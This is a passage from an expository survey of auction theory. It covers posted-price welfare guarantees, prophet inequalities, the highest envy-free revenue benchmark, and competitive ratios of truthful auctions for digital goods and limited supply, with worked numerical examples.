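The earlier assignment market, where the three buyers value A and B at 70 and 60, 30 and 20, and 40 and 10, shows why. At the lowest clearing prices, 30 for A and 20 for B, all three buyers count A among their favourites. Two ties determine A's price. Buyer 2 is indifferent between A and nothing when A costs 30, and buyer 1 is indifferent between A and B when A costs 10 more than B. Both ties give the same price only because 30 happens to equal 20 + 70 − 60. If buyer 2 valued B at 21, the lowest prices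 would be 31 and 21, and buyer 2 would no longer want A. In general, each extra buyer who wants an item gives another formula for its price in terms of the buyers' values, and two formulas can agree only by coincidence.

The welfare loss is then at most 2mH, where m is the number of different items and H is the highest value anyone has for an item. With 10 items and values up to 100, the loss is at most 2,000, however many buyers there are. This bound holds only if buyers are willing to buy when they are indifferent between buying and leaving. Otherwise, welfare can fall to zero, as it did at prices of 100 and 1.

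Hsu and colleagues also consider a seller who doesn't know the buyers. The seller computes the lowest clearing prices for one group of buyers and posts them for a new group of the same size from the same population. If the seller has roughly m/ε² copies of an item, the new group's demand for it will very likely exceed supply by at most a fraction ε, however many buyers there are. If the highest possible welfare is large enough, the posted prices also come close to achieving it.

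### Prices set from a distribution

When there are few copies of each item, no fixed prices can suit every possible group of buyers, so the seller must accept some loss of welfare. In *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices*, Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2014) assume that the seller knows only the probability distribution of each buyer's values, and that these values are independent across buyers. The seller posts item prices, and the buyers come one at a time, in any order, and choose from what is left. For a wide class of buyers, there are prices that achieve at least half of the best expected welfare.

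The case of one item contains the main idea. Let w be the average of the highest value, p the price and q the probability that the item sells. Average revenue is qp. Each buyer finds the item unsold with probability at least 1 − q, whatever that buyer's own value, because they haven't chosen yet. A buyer who finds the item gains the amount by which their value exceeds p, if it does. Added up over the buyers, these amounts come to at least the highest value minus p. Welfare is revenue plus the buyers' gains, so

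average welfare ≥ qp + (1 − q)(w − p).

If the seller sets p = w/2, the right-hand side equals w/2 for every q. The welfare comes mostly from revenue when the item usually sells, and mostly from buyers' opportunity to buy it cheaply when it usually doesn't.

When buyers arrive one at a time, no seller can guarantee more than half of the optimal expected welfare. Suppose buyer 1 comes first and values the item at 1, and buyer 2 values it at 100 with probability 1% and at 0 otherwise. The higher of the two values is 1.99 on average. Selling to buyer 1 gives a welfare of 1, and waiting for buyer 2 also gives 1 on average. If buyer 2 instead values the item at 1,000 with probability 0.1%, the share is even closer to half.

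With several items, the argument works for XOS buyers, also called fractionally subadditive. Such a buyer has one or more lists of item values and values a bundle at its highest total across the lists. The class includes all gross substitutes and submodular buyers. A unit-demand buyer, for example, has one list for each item, with a positive value for that item only. Feldman and colleagues price each item at half its average contribution to the best welfare. With unit demand, this is half the item's average value to whoever gets it in the best matching.

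To bound the buyers' gains, suppose a buyer draws values for imaginary rivals from the known distributions, finds the bundle they would get against those rivals in the best allocation, and buys whatever is left of it. The buyer's real choice must be at least as good. Because each list adds up item values, losing some items doesn't reduce what the others contribute. The formula for one item therefore holds for each item separately, and summing over the items guarantees half of the best expected welfare. The guarantee weakens when items are worth more together, in proportion to how many items depend on one another, and a seller may then prefer to price whole bundles.

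Feldman and colleagues contrast sequential sales with prices that must satisfy all buyers at once. With XOS buyers, such prices can lose nearly all the welfare, by a factor that grows linearly with the size of the market, even when the seller knows every value and may leave items unsold. Sequential sales do better because the prices don't have to satisfy a later buyer whose favourite item has already sold.

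The guarantee of one half also holds when the seller knows the values exactly, but the best possible guarantee in that case could be as high as the two thirds from the three-buyer example. Cohen-Addad and colleagues report a guarantee slightly above one half, just over 0.51, for unit-demand buyers whose values are all 0 or 1.

### How much must the seller know?

An average can depend on events too rare to observe. If a buyer values an item at a million with probability one in a million, this adds 1 to the average, but a seller who has seen a thousand past buyers has almost certainly never seen it happen. The right-hand side of the formula for one item is also w/2 when q is one half, whatever the price, so the seller can instead aim for prices at which each item sells half the time. *Online Combinatorial Allocations and Auctions with Few Samples* (2024) proves that such "median" prices also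 secure half of the best expected welfare for XOS buyers.

*Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) shows how to learn suitable prices from few samples. The seller picks a price list at random from a distribution under which each item sells about half the time on average. If the seller knows the order in which buyers arrive, a number of samples proportional to log log m, which hardly grows with the number of items m, is enough to get arbitrarily close to half of the optimal welfare. With no samples but with buyers arriving in random order, a related mechanism secures a share proportional to 1/log log m for any XOS values.

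### Do more copies help?

For a single item with many copies, one fixed price comes close to the best welfare. In *How Many Prices Suffice?*, Huang (2026) proves that with several items, fixed prices guarantee exactly half of the best welfare, however many copies each item has and even with unit demand. Huang's introductory example is a theatre that sells tickets to an afternoon and an evening show. If the evening show sells out early, some of its customers may switch to the afternoon. If the afternoon price is low enough to fill the seats on a quiet day, those customers may take all the seats on a busy day before the people who value them most arrive.

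The seller can do better by raising an item's price as its copies sell. Huang's results for unit-demand buyers give these shares of the best expected welfare when there are many copies of each item.

| Pricing | Share the seller can guarantee | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed price per item | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two prices per item, the higher one for later copies | 9/13, about 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Many prices per item, rising as copies sell | About 0.73 | 0.83 |
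| Prices that respond to the stock of all items and to who is coming next | Approaches 1 | 1 |

One extra price thus brings most of the improvement known for prices that depend only on an item's own sales. The result in the last row comes from *Multi-Unit Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2025) and covers all XOS buyers. In Huang's worst cases for fixed prices, the number of different items grows exponentially with the number of copies. Fixed prices come close to the best welfare when there are many copies relative to the number of different items, as in a theatre with two shows and hundreds of seats.

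### Beyond XOS buyers

A buyer is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. This class is wider than XOS, and the guarantee of one half does not extend to it. Cristi and Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Competitive Ratio for Subadditive Online Combinatorial Auctions*, construct a case with four buyers in which no rule that decides as buyers arrive reaches half of the best expected welfare, and a larger case that lowers the limit to about 0.444. Correa and Cristi proved in 2023 that some rule always secures one sixth of the best expected welfare, and Kroll, MacRury, Reiffenhäuser and Sundaram raised this to one quarter in 2026. Chawla and Dang (2026), in *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations*, show that a seller who has seen only one past sample of each buyer's values can still secure 1/120.

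These rules allocate items directly, but a seller who knows the order of arrival can turn the best such rule into prices. The seller prices each bundle at the welfare that later buyers are expected to lose without it, which is the VCG payment with an average in place of reported values. The buyer then chooses the bundle that maximizes expected total welfare, and has no reason to lie. However, these prices differ from buyer to buyer and apply to bundles, so they are not a single list of item prices. For subadditive buyers, the best known guarantee for fixed item prices is a share proportional to 1/log log m, which Dütting, Kesselheim and Lucier (2020) prove in *An O(log log m) Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*. MacRury, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations*, list as an open problem whether any kind of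 item prices can secure a share that doesn't shrink as the number of items grows.

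## Why is the highest envy-free revenue used as a target for truthful auctions?

The guarantees for posted prices concern welfare, and most rely on a known distribution of buyers' values. For revenue without a known distribution, the benchmark is the highest envy-free revenue (EFO). It grew out of a simpler benchmark used by Goldberg and colleagues, who compared auctions of goods in unlimited supply with the revenue from the best single price for the buyers' actual values. Hartline's *Mechanism Design and Approximation* (2016) gives the example of a seller with 100 copies of a good and 100 buyers who each want one. If the buyers' values are 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 100, the best single price earns 2,550, from 50 buyers who pay 51 each, whereas it earns 100 if every value is 1.

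Hartline and Yan (2010), in *Envy, Truth, and Profit*, point out that a single price is envy-free, since every buyer gets the same offer. They generalise the single-price benchmark to sellers with limited stock by using the highest envy-free revenue (EFO). EFO equals the revenue from the best single price when copies are unlimited, but can be higher when they are limited.

### Which allocations can be free of envy?

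Each buyer i has one value, vᵢ, for being served, and xᵢ and pᵢ again stand for the buyer's chance of service and average payment. No buyer's average utility may be negative. Buyers 1 to n are numbered from highest value to lowest. The setting is symmetric, meaning that any possible allocation stays possible if two buyers swap places. This holds for identical units, and for ad positions if clicks depend only on the position.

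Suppose buyers i and j don't envy each other, so vᵢxᵢ − pᵢ ≥ vᵢxⱼ − pⱼ, and the same holds with i and j swapped. Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (vᵢ − vⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) ≥ 0. So the buyer with the higher value must get service at least as often. Conversely, any allocation with this property has payments that make it envy-free. To find the highest such payments, charge buyer n their full value, vₙxₙ, and then work upwards:

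pᵢ = pᵢ₊₁ + vᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)

If buyer i paid any more, they would envy buyer i + 1. Each extra bit of service is priced at the value of the lowest-value buyer who gets it. Each buyer therefore finds their own service worth its price and the extra service that higher-value buyers get too expensive, so nobody envies anybody. The same calculation gives the highest envy-free payments in the search advertising example, 400 and 1,400.

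The term vᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) is part of the payments of buyers 1 to i, so it counts i times in the total. If we write R(i) = i × vᵢ, then

revenue = R(1)(x₁ − x₂) + R(2)(x₂ − x₃) + … + R(n)xₙ

R(i) is the revenue from selling to the top i buyers at the price vᵢ. The highest envy-free revenue from an allocation is therefore a weighted sum of single-price revenues. In the advertising example, R(1) is 10 and R(2) is 8 per click, and each step up brings 100 more clicks, so revenue is 10 × 100 + 8 × 100, which again comes to 1,800.

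### When a lottery beats every single price

Devanur and colleagues give an example with two identical units and three buyers, who value a unit at 6, 4 and 4. A price of 6 earns 6, and a price of 4 sells both units and earns 8. But the seller can earn 9 by selling one unit to the first buyer for 5 and drawing lots between the other two for the right to buy the second unit at 4. The first buyer gains 1. Taking a low buyer's place would mean a half chance of buying a unit worth 6 for 4, which is also a gain of 1 on average, so the first buyer has no envy. The lottery earns more because unreliable service is less tempting to the first buyer, who will pay extra to avoid it. (The envy condition applies before the draw. Afterwards, the first buyer has paid 1 more than the other winner for the same thing.)

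| Number of buyers, i | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(i), revenue from one price | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| R̄(i), the curve without its dent | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Increase in R̄ from the previous column | 6 | 3 | 3 |

On a plot of R, the point for two buyers lies below the straight line between its neighbours. The concave hull R̄ is the lowest curve that has no such dents and never falls below R. Its value at two buyers is 9. The lottery also earns 9 because it gives the buyers chances of 1, ½ and ½, so by the revenue formula it earns half of R(1) plus half of R(3), or 3 + 6.

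In general, replacing R with R̄ in the revenue formula never lowers the total, because xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ is never negative. The total stays the same if buyers i and i + 1 have equal chances of winning at every i where R is below R̄. For k identical units, EFO is therefore the highest value of R̄ up to k.

The increases in R̄ are called virtual values, φᵢ, and rearranging the formula shows that the revenue of any envy-free outcome is at most φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ + … + φₙxₙ. To reach EFO, the seller serves the buyers with the highest virtual values, draws lots among buyers whose virtual values are equal and turns away anyone whose virtual value is negative. For the painting that three buyers value at 10, 6 and 3, R is 10, 12 and 9, so the virtual values are 10, 2 and −3. If the seller had plenty of copies, serving the third buyer would bring in 3 but lower the other two buyers' price from 6 to 3, so revenue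 would fall by 3.

Myerson's theory of optimal auctions has the same structure. A seller who knows the distribution of values can plot revenue against the probability of a sale, fill in any dips to make the curve concave, and use its slopes as virtual values. If buyers' values are independent draws from that distribution, the auction with the highest average revenue serves the buyers with the highest virtual values. The highest-revenue envy-free outcome applies Myerson's rule to the buyers' actual values, as if each were equally likely.

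### Envy-free payments and truthful payments

Unlike envy-freeness, truthfulness also depends on bids that nobody made. For the painting, the highest envy-free revenue (EFO) is 10, because the first buyer pays full value and the others get nothing that the first buyer could envy.

Suppose the seller uses the same virtual values in a truthful auction. The auction rejects bids below 6, treats bids from 6 to just under 10 as equal, ranks bids of 10 or more above them, and breaks ties at random. If the first buyer bids 6, they tie with the second buyer and get the painting for 6 half the time, an average gain of 2. Bidding honestly must gain them at least as much, so the auction can charge them at most 8.

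The two kinds of payment have nearly the same formula. Writing vₙ₊₁ = xₙ₊₁ = 0, we have

- envy-free: pᵢ = sum over j from i to n of (vⱼ − vⱼ₊₁)(xᵢ − xⱼ₊₁)
- truthful: pᵢ = sum over j from i to n of (vⱼ − vⱼ₊₁)(xᵢ − yⱼ₊₁)

where yⱼ₊₁ is the chance of service that buyer i would have after bidding vⱼ₊₁. For the painting, the first formula gives 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 and the second gives 4 × ½ + 3 + 3 = 8. They differ because a buyer who imitates a lower one also changes the competition. The truthful formula holds if the auction's cut-offs, here 6 and 10, are all values of actual buyers.

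Devanur and colleagues use this comparison to prove that, under the same condition on cut-offs, truthful payments are at least half the envy-free ones for the same virtual values. Suppose buyer i lowers their bid to match that of a lower buyer j, so that the two have equal chances of being served. The lower bid can't increase the average number of these two buyers who get served, so buyer i's new chance is at most the average of the two old ones. Buyer i therefore loses at least half of the original gap between their chances, and each term in the truthful formula is at least half the matching term in the envy-free formula. The proof assumes only that the seller can drop any buyer from a group that can be served together.

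Truthful payments also can't exceed the envy-free ones if a lower bid from buyer i never reduces buyer j's chance of winning. Under this condition, a buyer i who lowers their bid to match buyer j's has at least the chance that buyer j had before. The condition always holds with identical units, because a lower bid only makes buyer i a weaker competitor.

It also holds in a wider class of settings called matroids. In a matroid, the seller can drop a buyer from any group that can be served together, and if one such group is larger than another, some buyer from the larger group can join the smaller one. One example is a market where each buyer has a list of acceptable items and values everything on it equally. In any matroid, the seller can find the group with the highest total value by going through the buyers from highest value to lowest and accepting everyone who still fits, so the choice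 depends only on the order of the values.

So in a matroid, the truthful revenue from such an auction is between half and all of the envy-free revenue. It is 80% for the painting and can be much closer to 100%. In one of Hartline's examples, a seller has 20 units, ten buyers value a unit at 10 and 80 buyers value one at 2. EFO is 110, because the ten high buyers pay 9 each and the others draw lots for the remaining ten units at a price of 2. If one high buyer bids 2 instead, 81 buyers draw lots for eleven units, and the chance of winning rises from 12.5% to 13.6%. A truthful auction can therefore charge each high buyer only about 8.91, so its revenue is about 109.

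But the seller has to fix the cut-offs before seeing the bids. If the seller of the painting calculated them from the bids, the first buyer could bid 7 and lower the top cut-off from 10 to 7 and the price from 8 to 6.5. A truthful auction has to estimate each buyer's cut-offs from the other buyers' bids, which reduces revenue further.

### Why the highest value doesn't count

For matroids, these results give EFO an economic meaning. No auction based on virtual values earns more than EFO on any input, and Myerson's best auction for any distribution is one of these auctions. So if a truthful auction had factor β against EFO, it would earn at least 1/β of the best possible average revenue for every distribution, without the seller knowing which distribution was the right one. (This doesn't contradict the earlier example of fixed offers of 10 and 6 that beat EFO, because those offers treat the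 two buyers differently, and virtual values drawn from one distribution don't.)

No truthful auction achieves a constant factor against EFO. If the values are 1,000,000, 1 and 1, EFO is 1,000,000, but the seller has no reason, based on the other two bids, to ask the first buyer for anything near that much. The seller would face the same problem with a single buyer whose value could be anything.

Devanur and colleagues therefore replace the highest value with a copy of the second-highest before calculating EFO, and call this benchmark EFO⁽²⁾. With two units and buyers whose values are 6, 4 and 4, it is the EFO of 4, 4 and 4, which is 8 instead of 9. For the painting it is 6, the revenue of the second-price auction.

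The new benchmark can be lower than the revenue of the best auction for a known distribution. It falls far short only when most of the money comes from one exceptionally rich buyer. Suppose there are two buyers, and each values an item at a million with probability one in a million and at zero otherwise. A posted price of a million earns about 2 on average. The second-price auction earns a millionth on average, because it brings in money only when both buyers have the high value.

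To exclude such cases, Devanur and colleagues require that the distribution be tail-regular, meaning that when the seller has one item, the second-price auction earns on average at least half as much as the best auction. Whether a distribution meets this condition depends on the number of buyers. In the last example, with ten million buyers, about ten would value the item at a million, so the second-price auction would almost always earn the full million. A theorem of Bulow and Klemperer implies that all regular distributions, which have concave revenue curves, satisfy the condition if there are at least two buyers.

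An auction with factor β against EFO⁽²⁾ in a matroid setting has factor at most 3β against the best auction for any tail-regular distribution. The proof splits the best auction's revenue into two parts.

1. The buyers other than the highest pay at most EFO⁽²⁾ in total, on every input. Truthful payments are no higher than envy-free ones, and if these buyers don't envy one another, they can't pay more than the best envy-free outcome would collect from them.
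2. The highest buyer pays on average at most what the best auction of a single item would earn, because the seller could serve this buyer alone. By tail regularity, that is at most twice the average second-highest value, and EFO⁽²⁾ is at least the second-highest value.

Together, the two parts come to at most three times the average of EFO⁽²⁾.

Hartline's textbook uses a later version of the benchmark, which replaces the highest value with twice the second-highest and removes the factor of 3 for regular distributions. Suppose two buyers compete for one item, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best auction sets a reserve price of ½ and earns 5/12 on average. That is more than the older benchmark, which averages ⅓, but less than the later version, which averages ⅔.

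Hartline proves that for identical units, at least two buyers and any regular distribution, the later benchmark is on average at least the revenue of the best auction. With two buyers and two units, this follows from Bulow and Klemperer's theorem that a second-price auction with two buyers earns on average at least as much as the best posted price with one buyer. Doubling both amounts shows that twice the second-highest value is on average at least the most the seller can earn from two buyers. For more buyers, Hartline holds the third-highest value fixed and considers two cases. If it is below the best reserve price, only the top two buyers can win, and the two-buyer result applies. If it is above, the benchmark is at least the best auction's revenue on every such input.

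The two versions agree when supply is unlimited, but they can differ by a factor of 2 when there is a single item. With one item, the second-price auction has factor 1 against the older version and factor 2 against the later one, so a reported factor is hard to interpret unless its source specifies the version.

### Is a reserve price a good enough target?

Earlier research often compared auctions with VCG plus the best reserve price for the actual values. The seller turns away everyone below the reserve and runs VCG with the remaining buyers. For regular distributions and identical units, VCG with a reserve price is the best auction. For other distributions, it may not be. Hartline and Yan give the example of zoos and car dealers that both advertise on searches for "jaguar". The two groups value clicks very differently, so the revenue curve can be non-concave, and a lottery can earn more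 than any reserve price.

For k identical units, VCG with the best reserve earns the highest R(i) for i up to k, while EFO is the highest point of R̄. The difference is at most a factor of 2. If R̄ has its highest point at k and R has a dent there, R̄(k) is on a straight line between R(i) and R(j), with i below k and j above it. Devanur and colleagues show that

R̄(k) ≤ R(i) + (k/j)R(j) = R(i) + k × vⱼ ≤ R(i) + R(k)

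The last step holds because buyer k's value is at least buyer j's. A reserve price can earn either R(i) or R(k), so the larger of the two is at least half of EFO.

The difference can be nearly that large. Suppose the seller has 20 units, one buyer values a unit at 20 and 999 buyers value one at 1. The seller earns at most 20 with any reserve price. In the best envy-free outcome, the first buyer pays about 19.64 to be certain of a unit, and the others draw lots for the remaining 19, with each winner paying 1. Revenue is about 38.6.

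In general matroids the factor has no upper limit. Devanur and colleagues construct a market with m types of submarket, each of which sells one item to its own group of buyers, and the group sizes vary greatly between types. To earn the most, the seller must treat a different range of values as equal in each type of submarket. A reserve price can do the equivalent for only one type, so VCG with the best reserve earns a share of the best revenue proportional to 1/m. This gap matters more in theory than in practice, since the construction needs roughly m³ᵐ⁻¹ buyers, about 10²⁹ for ten types.

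EFO is also easier to work with when the supply is uncertain. Suppose one buyer values a unit at 10, ten others value one at 3, and the seller will have either one unit or eleven with equal probability. EFO is 10 in the first case and 33 in the second, for an average of 21.5. The best single reserve price for both cases is 3, which earns 3 and 33, for an average of 18.

Ad positions are equivalent to an uncertain supply. The positions with 200 and 100 clicks are equivalent to selling one unit for 100 of the clicks and two units for the other 100, and EFO for the positions is the sum of EFO for these two parts. A similar calculation works for matroids if the buyers' roles are random. Hartline gives this as a reason to prefer the envy-free benchmark, because an approximation factor proved for identical units then carries over to ad positions and matroids.

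### Buyers who are not interchangeable

Envy makes sense only if buyers could take one another's places, which they can't if one needs two items and another needs one. Hartline and Yan deal with this by allowing the buyers to have any values but assigning at random which buyer needs which items.

Hartline defends this assumption by pointing out that if all values are independent draws from one distribution, shuffling the roles doesn't change the best auction's average revenue. A seller who wants a guarantee for every such distribution therefore loses nothing by making the assumption. But the argument doesn't cover buyers whose values come from different distributions. Suppose a software firm sells to ten companies that value a licence at 10 and 100 students who value one at 1. EFO is 110, from selling to everyone at a price of 1. If the firm can tell the two groups apart, it can offer companies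 a price of 10 and students a price of 1, which is truthful and earns 200. EFO rules out such offers because the companies would envy the students, so it is too low a target for this seller.

Some auctions designed for this setting, where roles are random, are truthful only if buyers don't know their roles when they bid, although those that serve buyers by virtual value are truthful either way.

### Settings that are not matroids

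The justification for EFO is weaker when the groups of buyers the seller can serve don't form a matroid. Suppose a seller has two items, and three buyers are randomly assigned roles: one role needs both items, and each of the other two needs a different item. The seller can serve either the buyer who needs both items or the other two buyers. Neither of those two can be served alongside the first buyer, so the groups don't form a matroid.

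Devanur and colleagues construct examples of this kind in which a truthful auction earns more than EFO. In the smallest one, the buyers' values are very close to 12, 9 and 8, so R is 12, 18 and 24, and the virtual values are about 12, 6 and 6. The exact values make the two small virtual values add up to very slightly more than the large one, so the auction always serves the pair, whoever is in it, and each buyer is served two thirds of the time. Since all three have the same chance of being served, nobody will pay more than anyone else. Each pays 8 when served, and EFO is 16.

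The truthful payments depend on who has which role.

| Who needs both items | How often | Truthful payments | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer with value 9 or 8 | Two thirds of the time | Both winners pay 8, since either could lower their bid to 8 and still win | 16 |
| The buyer with value 12 | One third of the time | The pair wins so narrowly that each must pay full value, 9 and 8 | 17 |

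The average truthful revenue is 16⅓. In a matroid, a buyer who imitates a buyer with a lower value does at least as well as that buyer did. In this example, if the buyer with value 9 lowers their bid to 8, both members of the pair can lose, so the auction can charge that buyer more.

The truthful revenue exceeds EFO by about 2% in this example. In similar examples where the seller can serve either one buyer or a larger group, the excess rises to about 5%, then shrinks as the group grows. Hartline and Yan write that such cases "seem pathological". Devanur and colleagues still consider the benchmark worth approximating, but acknowledge having no formal justification for it outside matroids. Their proof for matroids needs EFO to be at least the truthful revenue on every input, which fails here. It would be enough for EFO to be at least the best auction's revenue on average whenever the buyers'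 values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Hartline and Yan suggest that this may be true but leave it open.

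## How close do truthful auctions come to the highest envy-free revenue?

Digital goods such as films and software are the simplest case, because copies cost almost nothing to make and the seller can serve everyone. With unlimited copies, EFO⁽²⁾ is the highest revenue a single price can earn while selling at least two copies. If three buyers value a copy at 12, 9 and 5, a price of 9 earns 18 and a price of 5 earns 15, so EFO⁽²⁾ is 18. *Auctions with Price Predictions* notes that EFO⁽²⁾ is still the standard benchmark for digital goods.

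### Why the seller needs coin flips

In a truthful auction, the price a buyer faces may depend only on the other buyers' bids, so the auction can't charge everyone the price that would earn the most from all the bids. It can instead offer each buyer the price that would earn the most from everyone else's bids. Goldberg and colleagues show that this comes close to the best single-price revenue if many buyers draw their values independently from one bounded distribution, but that it can earn far less on some lists of values.

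Suppose ten buyers value a copy at 100 and 990 buyers value one at 1. Prices of 100 and 1 both earn 1,000. The auction offers each buyer the price that would earn the most from the others. Without one high buyer, a price of 100 earns 900 and a price of 1 earns 999, so the auction offers that buyer a price of 1. Without one low buyer, a price of 100 earns 1,000 and a price of 1 earns 999, so the auction offers that buyer a price of 100, which the buyer refuses. Only the ten high buyers buy, at 1 each, so revenue is 10.

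Goldberg and colleagues prove that no truthful auction that is deterministic and treats buyers symmetrically can guarantee a fixed fraction of the benchmark. Suppose each of the n buyers values a copy at either n or 1. The price a buyer faces can then depend only on how many of the others bid n. If that price is above 1 when none of them do, the auction earns nothing when every value is 1. Otherwise, let k be the largest number of others bidding n at which the price is still at most 1, and suppose k + 1 buyers have value n. Each of these buyers faces k others bidding n and pays at most 1. Each remaining buyer faces k + 1 others bidding n, so the price is above 1 and they don't buy. Revenue is at most k + 1, while the benchmark is at least n(k + 1), so the ratio between them grows without limit as n grows.

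This theorem does not apply to auctions that treat buyers with identical bids differently or that use randomness. Most later research has studied randomized auctions.

### Random sampling, step by step

Goldberg and colleagues' best-known auction uses one half of the market to set prices for the other.

1. Flip a fair coin for each bid to put it in group A or group B.
2. Find the single price that would earn the most from each group.
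3. Offer group A's price to everyone in group B, and group B's price to everyone in group A.

The auction is truthful because no buyer's bid affects the price they face. Three buyers with values of 12, 9 and 5 can be split in four ways, each with probability ¼.

| Split | Price from the first group, and who accepts it | Price from the second group, and who accepts it | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
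| 12, 9 and 5 together | 9, nobody left to buy | None | 0 |
| 12 against 9 and 5 | 12, nobody | 5, the buyer with value 12 | 5 |
| 9 against 12 and 5 | 9, the buyer with value 12 | 12, nobody | 9 |
| 5 against 12 and 9 | 5, both | 9, nobody | 10 |

Average revenue is 6, a third of the benchmark. The auction does worse with two buyers whose values are 11 and 10, where the benchmark is 20. The coin flips separate the buyers half the time, and then the first buyer pays 10 and the second refuses to pay 11. Average revenue is 5, a quarter of the benchmark, so the auction can't guarantee a factor better than 4.

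Goldberg and colleagues proved that the factor is finite, but their bound was weak. Feige and co-authors lowered it to 15, and Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan (2013), in *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods*, lowered it to 4.68. Their proof separates the effect of the coin flips from the effect of the buyers' values. Suppose the benchmark price sells to ten buyers, four of whom land in group A. That price would earn 40% of the benchmark from group A, so A's own best price earns at least that much from A. When the auction offers A's best price to group B, the revenue depends on how many of the buyers above that price are in B compared with A. The lowest value of this ratio at any point in the ranked list of bids depends only on the coin flips, so averaging over all coin flips gives a guarantee that holds for any values.

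The auction earns at least 1/4 of the benchmark when at least six bids are at or above the benchmark price, and at least 1/4.68 otherwise. As the number of such bids grows, the guarantee improves to 1/3.52. Alaei and colleagues also found lists with arbitrarily many such bids on which the auction earns less than 1/2.65 of the benchmark. Having many potential sales doesn't guarantee revenue close to the benchmark, because a few very high bids can lead one group to choose a price that almost nobody in the other group will pay.

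Goldberg and colleagues reach a factor of exactly 4 by using the two groups differently. Their auction calculates the best single-price revenue of each group, then tries to raise that amount from the other group. To raise an amount C, it finds the largest k such that the k highest bidders would each pay C/k, and charges them that price. If no such k exists, it sells nothing to that group. This succeeds whenever the group's own best single-price revenue is at least C, so the auction always raises at least the smaller of the two amounts.

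The proof of the factor is much shorter than the one for random sampling. Suppose the benchmark sells k copies at price p. If k′ of those buyers land in one group and k″ in the other, the auction earns at least p times the smaller of k′ and k″. For k = 2, the smaller number is 1 with probability ½, so it averages ½, a quarter of k. For k = 3, it is 1 with probability ¾, so it averages ¾, again a quarter of k. For larger k, the average is a larger share of k, and that share approaches one half as k grows.

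### The best possible factor

Later auctions reached factors of 3.39, 3.25 and 3.12. In 2004, Goldberg and three co-authors showed that no truthful auction can guarantee a factor below 2.42 for every number of buyers. They draw each buyer's value at random so that it exceeds y with probability 1/y, for every y ≥ 1. Any price p of at least 1 then earns p × 1/p = 1 on average from each buyer, and no truthful auction earns more than n on average from n buyers.

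The benchmark is higher because it depends on the values actually drawn. With two buyers it is twice the lower value, which is 2 on average, so the benchmark averages 4 while the auction averages at most 2. So for at least one pair of values, the benchmark is at least twice the auction's revenue. The second-price auction matches this bound because it always earns the lower value, which is half the benchmark.

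In *Optimal Competitive Auctions*, Chen, Gravin and Lu (2014) proved that this random draw gives the exact answer for every number of buyers. Their theorem covers any benchmark that never falls when a value rises. A factor is achievable exactly when the draw doesn't rule it out on the set of all lists of values or on any upward-closed set of lists, meaning one that still contains each of its lists after any values in that list increase. The proof builds suitable prices in small steps for bids on a grid, so it doesn't produce a rule as simple as random sampling.

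The theorem also gave the best factor for a second benchmark, MAXV. A seller with unlimited copies can limit the supply to k copies and sell them by VCG, which charges each of the k highest bidders the (k+1)th-highest bid. MAXV is the revenue from the best k for the actual values. For values of 12, 9 and 5, selling one copy earns 9 and selling two earns 10, so MAXV is 10.

| Number of buyers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Very many |
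|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best factor against the best single price | 2 | 2.17 | 2.24 | 2.36 | 2.42 |
| Best factor against MAXV | 1 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.58 | 1.72 |

(The first limit is just under 2.43, but the literature writes it as 2.42. The second is e − 1.)

MAXV is lower than the best single-price revenue because the buyer whose value sets the price doesn't pay. When the third-highest value sets the price, the best single price collects it from three buyers and the limited-supply auction collects it from two. The difference is at most a factor of 2 and shrinks as the number of sales grows. A truthful auction could earn MAXV if the seller happened to choose the right supply, so the factor of 1.72 measures only the revenue lost by not knowing that supply. To match the best single price, the seller would also need to charge the last buyer full value without using that buyer's bid. A good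 part of the gap between 2.42 and 1 therefore comes from comparing auctions with a revenue that no truthful auction can reliably earn, even with two buyers.

### Limited supply, ad positions and matroids

If the seller has only k units, Devanur and colleagues convert an auction for digital goods as follows.

1. Run VCG for k units, so that the k highest bidders win at the next bid.
2. Run the digital-goods auction with only those k bidders.
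3. Sell to the bidders who win both times, at the higher of their two prices.

Goldberg and colleagues had already shown that this preserves the auction's factor against the best single price that sells between 2 and k units. But EFO⁽²⁾ can be up to twice the revenue from that price, because the seller can draw lots among the lower buyers. So a digital-goods auction with factor β becomes a limited-supply auction with factor 2β. The earlier best digital-goods factor of 3.12 gave 6.24, and the optimal factor of 2.42 gives 4.84.

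Chen, Gravin and Lu (2014), in *Competitive analysis via benchmark decomposition*, noticed that this overestimates the lottery revenue. They show that EFO⁽²⁾ exceeds the best single-price revenue by at most (k − 2) times the (k + 1)th value, which is less than plain VCG earns from selling k units. In the earlier example of 20 units, ten buyers with value 10 and 80 with value 2, EFO⁽²⁾ is 110 and the best single price earns 100. The difference of 10 is within the bound of 18 × 2 = 36, and VCG earns 40.

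The seller can then mix two auctions. If one has factor a against the first part of a benchmark and the other has factor b against the second part, the seller runs the first with probability a/(a + b) and the second with probability b/(a + b). On average, each contributes at least 1/(a + b) of its part, so the mixture has factor a + b against the whole benchmark. Here a is at most 2.42 and b is less than 1, so the mixture's factor is at most 3.42. The paper's abstract prints 3.24, but its theorem gives 3.42. No auction can beat 2.42, because that limit already holds for unlimited supply, which is a special case. The paper conjectures that 2.42 is also achievable with limited supply.

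Moving from identical units to ad positions or matroids causes no further loss relative to the envy-free benchmark. The previous section explained why for auctions that serve buyers by virtual value, and Devanur and colleagues extend the result to any truthful auction. For positions with 200 and 100 clicks, the seller works out each buyer's chance of winning in the one-unit auction and in the two-unit auction, and averages the two. Some lottery over assignments to positions always gives each buyer that average chance. For a matroid, the seller runs the equivalent position auction, ranks the buyers by the position they won, and serves them in that order, skipping any who don't fit. Setting up the position auction requires knowing how often a buyer of each rank would be served under random roles, which can be hard to compute.

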